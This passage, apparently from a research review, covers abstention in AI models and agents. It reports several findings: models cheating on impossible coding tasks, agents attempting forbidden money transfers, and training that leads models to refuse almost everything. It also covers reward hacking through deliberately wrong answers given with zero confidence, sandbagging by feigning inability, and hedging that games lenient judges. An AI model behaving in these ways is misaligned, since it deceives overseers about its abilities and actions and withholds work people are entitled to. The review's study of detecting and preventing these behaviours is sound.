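The exit gave the models a signal to use and also freed them from further failed attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Avoiding repeated feedback probably explains only a small part of the drop in cheating, because allowing several submissions had raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average across all the models.

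Changing the instructions was sometimes enough. On shorter programming problems without extra tools, telling the model to stop and explain lowered GPT-5's cheating rate to 1%, from as much as 92% with looser instructions. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. In the larger software projects, a similar change of wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and adding the working exit lowered it to 9%. These models date from 2025, so a developer should repeat the comparison on a current one, but the exit is easy to add.

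### What should count as declining?

A sentence can be a complete refusal from a chatbot, which produces only text, but from an agent it is a claim about its actions that an auditor has to check against the record of tool calls. That record should include attempts as well as completed actions. In *AgentAbstain*, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A log of only completed transfers would have made it look as if they had declined.

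An explicit decline call has an advantage over a written refusal or simply making no call, because software can enforce it directly. When an agent calls `escalate_to_human`, the program can cancel any other calls in the same turn, withdraw the agent's tools and pass the request to a person. If the agent only writes "I can't do that", a classifier has to recognise the refusal before the program can respond in these ways.

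The call can't undo anything the agent has already done, so software should hold irreversible actions until it has processed the whole turn. The call also doesn't replace limits on what the agent may access. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, all six models leaked less private data, but they found no sign that the models attempted fewer forbidden calls.

None of these studies measures how often an agent with a binding decline call makes a forbidden call before declining. A researcher could measure this by adding a binding decline call to Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios and checking the order of the calls in each run.

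Until then, a cautious auditor would count a run as a full decline only if the agent never attempted the action it should have withheld, didn't supply the withheld content in another form in its reply, and explicitly signaled that it was declining, in words or through a decline call. By this standard, an agent that stores "frustrated" for the untranscribed ticket and then calls `escalate_to_human` has not declined to guess, even though it asked for help.

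## Can training lead a model to overuse or exploit an abstention option?

When developers train a model to use an abstention option, the result depends on how they score abstentions. The model learns to guess if abstaining earns nothing, but it may stop answering if abstaining earns a small, certain reward. An agent that calls `escalate_to_human` on every ticket never stores a false mood, but it also does no useful work. A working abstention option reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, but that experiment involved no training.

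### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). In one of their examples, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three different wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?"

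The problem begins in pretraining. Unlike spelling, people's birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of such facts, that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

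Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and had an error rate above 75%, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

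To show how this affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table compares this check with answering once, by accuracy and by a score that deducts one point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, with check | Penalised score, single answer | Penalised score, with check |
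|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would discard the check.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been withholding some correct guesses. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, unlike the small open models in Moon's tests, whose abstention hardly changed. But the four models still abstained too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check,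 so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Paying a model to abstain

Several research teams have used this scoring as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's own replies and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward. The difference, called the reply's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

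TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this reward, Chow's rule says to answer if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Pan and colleagues describe TruthRL as the leading training method for abstention and credit it with reducing hallucination. Their own method, TIAR, adjusts TruthRL for the difficulty of each question. It adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. For example, if a model replies to a question eight times, with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and TIAR raises the advantage of each abstention by 0.5. With three right answers and one wrong one, it would lower the advantage by 0.5.

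Pan and colleagues apply this bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Adding it to the reward instead would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, so the rare correct answers would be reinforced less. When they tried this, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL.

On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a better F1 score for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Each model was trained only once, and 17 of 31 is close to what chance would produce, so TIAR's advantage is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that both rewards trained models to abstain sensibly without losing their ability to answer. However, TIAR with 30% of the full bonus had much worse F1 and accuracy than TIAR with the full bonus or none, which suggests that the training can be unstable.

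Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*To Answer or to Abstain*, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Correct answers earned a reward of 1, wrong answers earned 0, and the reply "not enough information" earned a fixed amount. When that amount was 0, the trained model answered 49.3% of questions correctly. When it was 0.05, the model refused 99.9% of questions.

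Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the model earned only about 0.05 per question by refusing, while the model that learned to search earned nearly ten times as much. A more likely explanation is that refusing gave the model a small, certain reward before it had learned to find answers. The next experiment supports this. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model, the same base model refused only 23.9% of questions when refusing earned 0.20, and 44.1% when refusing earned 0.80.

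AWA-RL sets a separate abstention reward for each question. It first estimates the model's chance $p$ of answering correctly, then gives a reward of $1-p^{\gamma}$ for abstaining, where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Answering is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.5 with $\gamma = 1$, and when it is above about 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.2$. The abstention reward also falls if the model refuses more often than these estimates predict. Per 1,000 questions, the model fine-tuned with $\gamma = 0.2$ gave about 279 wrong answers instead of 436, and 529 right answers instead of 552. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the method requires testing the model on every training question beforehand.

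### How a model comes to abstain on everything

Che and colleagues explain how a penalty for errors can cause abstention collapse, and why a model may then stay collapsed. In an invented example, half the tickets in a training set are easy, with a 0.95 chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. With an error penalty of $\lambda = 4$, answering an easy ticket earns 0.75 on average and answering a hard one loses 3. A model that answers everything averages −1.125, one that answers only the easy tickets averages 0.375, and one that never answers gets 0.

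The best policy is to answer only the easy tickets. But training changes parameters that affect how the model responds to every ticket, so training it to abstain on hard tickets also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. As the model moves towards abstaining on every ticket, its average reward rises from −1.125 to 0, and a developer tracking that number would see steady improvement.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should limit such changes. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To see why it fails here, let $v$ be the logit for answering, so that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and let $v_0$ be its original value. For a question that the model would get right with probability $q$, the push on $v$ is

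$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v-v_0)\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big).$$

The part $(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$ is the expected score for answering, and $\beta(v-v_0)$ is the pull back to the original model, with strength $\beta$. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Here are the values for an easy ticket, with $v_0 = 2$ and $\beta = 0.01$:

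| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.079 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| 0.0067 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| 0.000045 | 0.00003 | 0.000005 |

In the last row, the model has moved furthest from where it started, and training does the least to bring it back. The model answers about once in 22,000 attempts, so it almost never produces a correct answer for training to reward. The KL penalty for abstaining on everything is also small, about 0.02 points per ticket in this example. Che and colleagues show that a penalty based on the KL divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model's answer rate above some minimum, but standard training doesn't use it.

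In their theory, collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, different questions must share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and the model must be able to choose to abstain during training. If each question had its own adjustable logit, the model would learn something close to Chow's rule.

The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using factual questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. Yet when the software forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to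 97% of the time throughout training.

A control run shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. It removed only the reward signal from those questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In the collapsed model, the measured reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed into abstaining within ten steps, then began answering again after about 6,000 more. By the end its median probability of answering the same kind of question was 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many questions it could answer. Recovery is possible, but this was a single run and few developers would wait that long.

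GRPO can also change the penalty's effect without the developer noticing, because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is right and earns 1 point, its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong and loses 4 points, its advantage is −2.65. The division cancels the difference between 1 and 4, so training favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of the intended 80%. Once a model rarely answers, changing the size of the penalty has no effect on this threshold.

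TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues also suggest that their training questions may have been too easy for a model to lose points by answering everything. A developer can check this before training by scoring the original model with the planned penalty and treating a negative score as a warning. During training, the developer can track how often the model answers a fixed set of easy questions, which would reveal a collapse that doesn't show up in the average reward.

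### When answers improve in time

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the penalty on school mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 0.701 when it answered, so answering breaks even on average at a penalty of $0.701/0.299 = 2.34$. The prompt let the model finish with a number or with "I don't know". It abstained on 2% of held-out problems before training, and on these shares after 100 steps:

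| Penalty | Chance of being right needed to answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 0.90 | at least 99% (both runs) |

At 1.25 times break-even, answering lost points at first, but the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past 0.75 within 40 steps. At four times break-even, its accuracy rose only to between 0.77 and 0.80, well short of 0.90, and it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's improvement and the disappearance of the attempts it could learn from.

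Much of the abstention at the highest penalty follows from Chow's rule, because the model's average accuracy was below 0.90. But the model also abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, and for those problems "I don't know" was probably false.

If the outcome depends on which behavior a model learns first, a developer could train the desired behavior first. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on a logic task in which the model had to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. An unproved "yes" earned a fixed reward, and a "no" earned more, but only with a certificate that a program could verify. In three runs, the researchers first trained models to produce valid certificates, then switched to a less generous reward. These models still said "no" on at least 67% of the questions where it was correct. When the less generous reward was used from the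 start, the rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered.

The equivalent for abstention would be a low penalty at first and a higher one once accuracy has improved. The researchers did not test this on the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this approach, since their model collapsed only when they had not first trained it to search.

### Moving abstention out of training

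Che and colleagues propose a more thorough repair, which removes abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is the Brier score, which is best on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. After training, the software compares $c$ with Chow's threshold and abstains if it is too low. For a support ticket, the model would always name a mood, and the software would store `insufficient_evidence` instead when $c$ fell below 0.8.

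Because the model never stops answering during training, it keeps receiving rewards for correct answers. An operator can also change the threshold later without retraining, as with a refusal token.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared difference fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In one run, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, with a squared difference of 0.05. These are large improvements on a model that answers nothing, but there is still no comparison with a well-tuned abstention reward such as AWA-RL.

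A small probe read the models' confidence from their activations after the question, so the experiments don't show that the repair works for a confidence field that the model fills in itself. It might not, because Kumaran found that stated confidence reflects more than correctness. Che and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions. They did not test whether the collapse happens, or the repair works, with free-form refusals.

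### When being predictably wrong pays

If the reward for correctness, $\alpha$, is too small, a model can exploit the reward for accurate confidence by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, which is then perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking.

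One reward they tested, Brier-2, pays $1-2(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-2c^2$ for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and reports 0.3, its expected reward is

$$0.3\,(1 - 2 \times 0.7^2) + 0.7\,(-2 \times 0.3^2) = 0.006 - 0.126 = -0.12.$$

If the model writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, the answer counts as wrong and the reward is 0, so giving up is better by 0.12. In general, an honest attempt earns at best $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half.

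Brier-1, the same reward with 1 in place of 2, doesn't have this flaw. An honest attempt scores $p^2$ on average, or 0.09 in the example, so trying always has some value. A developer can test a reward of this type by comparing what it gives right and wrong answers at zero confidence. Brier-2 gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that is going to report zero confidence scores higher by being wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward creates no incentive to fail on purpose if it makes accurate confidence optimal and, at zero confidence, never scores a right answer below a wrong one.

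Brier-2's rewards, once halved, differ from Che and colleagues' reward with $\alpha = 0.5$ only by a constant, so the two give the same incentives. Che and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 and used 2. Brier-1 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where a model gains almost nothing by improving on a question it nearly always gets wrong.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5 3B after training with different rewards. For HotpotQA-Modified, the researchers removed two sources at random from the set that the questions are about, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them.

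| Questions | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.04 |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 |

With Brier-2, the model lost about 16% of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath it gave up almost entirely. But on BigMath it kept trying even on the hard problems, where its chance of success was usually so low that giving up would have earned more reward on average. Habits learned on the many BigMath problems it could solve may have carried over to the hard ones. If so, the same carry-over between questions that spreads abstention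 in Che and colleagues' experiments kept the model trying here. A flawed reward that looks harmless on one training set can therefore do serious damage on another.

Ordinary calibration checks wouldn't reveal the damage, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0 confidence is perfectly calibrated. A monitor that counts "Unknown" as an abstention could even record an improvement in honesty.

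None of these rewards settles how a model should respond to a question that has no answer. If asked for the mood on the untranscribed ticket, a model could reply "not enough information" with a confidence of 1, or guess "frustrated" with a confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should reward the first reply or the second. A developer has to choose one and label the examples consistently, because a program that reads only the confidence would treat the two replies as opposites.

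### Learned abstention and feigned inability

A collapsed model says "I don't know" about things it knows, and a model trained with Brier-2 writes "Unknown" for questions it could often answer. Both behaviors can be explained by the rewards, without any plan to mislead. A model that sandbags holds back an ability on purpose, for instance to appear less capable in a test, but its refusals could look the same in a log as those of the other two.

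Most of the evidence on sandbagging that Bottman and Oblomkov cite comes from models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag. In some of these studies, editing the models' activations restored the hidden ability. This is good evidence that models can feign inability while retaining the ability, but weak evidence about how often they do so without being told to, because the researchers induced the behaviour.

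Some behaviour in ordinary tests resembles sandbagging. Ling and colleagues' models gave false explanations, and Ensign and colleagues' Qwen model used a random-word tool to avoid answering. Neither test gave the model an obvious advantage in seeming less capable, so these results don't establish sandbagging.

An auditor who finds that a model has the right answer internally but gives a wrong one can't conclude from this alone that the model is sandbagging. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to distinguish conclusions that follow from ones that don't, before reinforcement learning began. In ten models that had collapsed into answering "yes", the unchanged probe still separated the two, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. An ordinary reward had produced models that gave wrong answers while their activations still distinguished right from wrong.

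Forcing a model to answer is a useful first test for needless abstention. Che and colleagues' collapsed model was right at least 94% of the time when it had to answer, so it hadn't needed to abstain. But a sandbagging model might answer wrongly on purpose, so wrong answers wouldn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Accuracy below chance on multiple-choice questions could come from deliberate underperformance, but it could also come from a reward like Brier-2, which gives a model credit for choosing an option that it can recognise as wrong.

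An auditor could instead vary the model's incentive to abstain. For example, the auditor could put the same questions in a practice quiz and in a test whose instructions say that high scorers will lose access to their tools. A model that has collapsed into abstaining because of a general penalty should abstain about equally often in both. If the model abstains much more on the test, the stated consequence is probably affecting it, and the auditor has a reason to suspect sandbagging. The auditor would still need to rule out confusion caused by the longer instructions.

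### Are verbal refusals exposed to the same pressures?

Abstaining in words does not prevent these failures. Zhang and colleagues' search agent collapsed into writing "not enough information", and the mathematics model collapsed into writing "I don't know". Tan and colleagues' model wrote "Unknown" even though it had no abstention option. However, these replies are short and nearly fixed, so they are more like a token than a conversational refusal.

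The theory suggests that a model with free-form refusals could also collapse into refusing almost everything. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, it rarely produces an answer that training can reward, however it words its refusals. Che and colleagues extend their proof to whole replies, but only if answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary language model. Collapse still occurred in their own experiment, which didn't meet that condition, so the proof's assumptions may be stricter than necessary.

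A developer would find it harder to notice that a model has collapsed into abstaining too often if it abstains in prose than if it uses a reserved token, because software can read the token's probability directly. Prose replies need a judge to classify them, and during training the judge's mistakes become part of the reward.

A model could learn to exploit those mistakes by hedging. Suppose it has a 0.6 chance of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4 and an abstention earns 0. A plain answer then earns −1 on average. But if the model writes "It might be Paris, though I can't be certain", a lenient judge might count the reply as correct if the answer is Paris and as an abstention if it isn't. The hedged reply would earn 0.6 on average and never lose points, so training would favour hedging every answer. Che and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their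 repair, whose guarantees weaken as a judge gives more credit to hedged text. A program that requires either one definite answer or `[IDK]` prevents this kind of hedging.

None of these training experiments measured safety refusals, where the incentives are similar but the errors are different. If a reward only penalised harmful replies, a model could maximise it by refusing everything. OpenAI's safe-completion reward reduces this risk because a flat refusal earns little. The search agent collapsed into abstaining for a reward of only 0.05, but it had not yet learned to earn more by answering. A model that already answers harmless requests well should be less vulnerable. A developer could check this by tracking how often the model refuses a fixed set of harmless requests during training.
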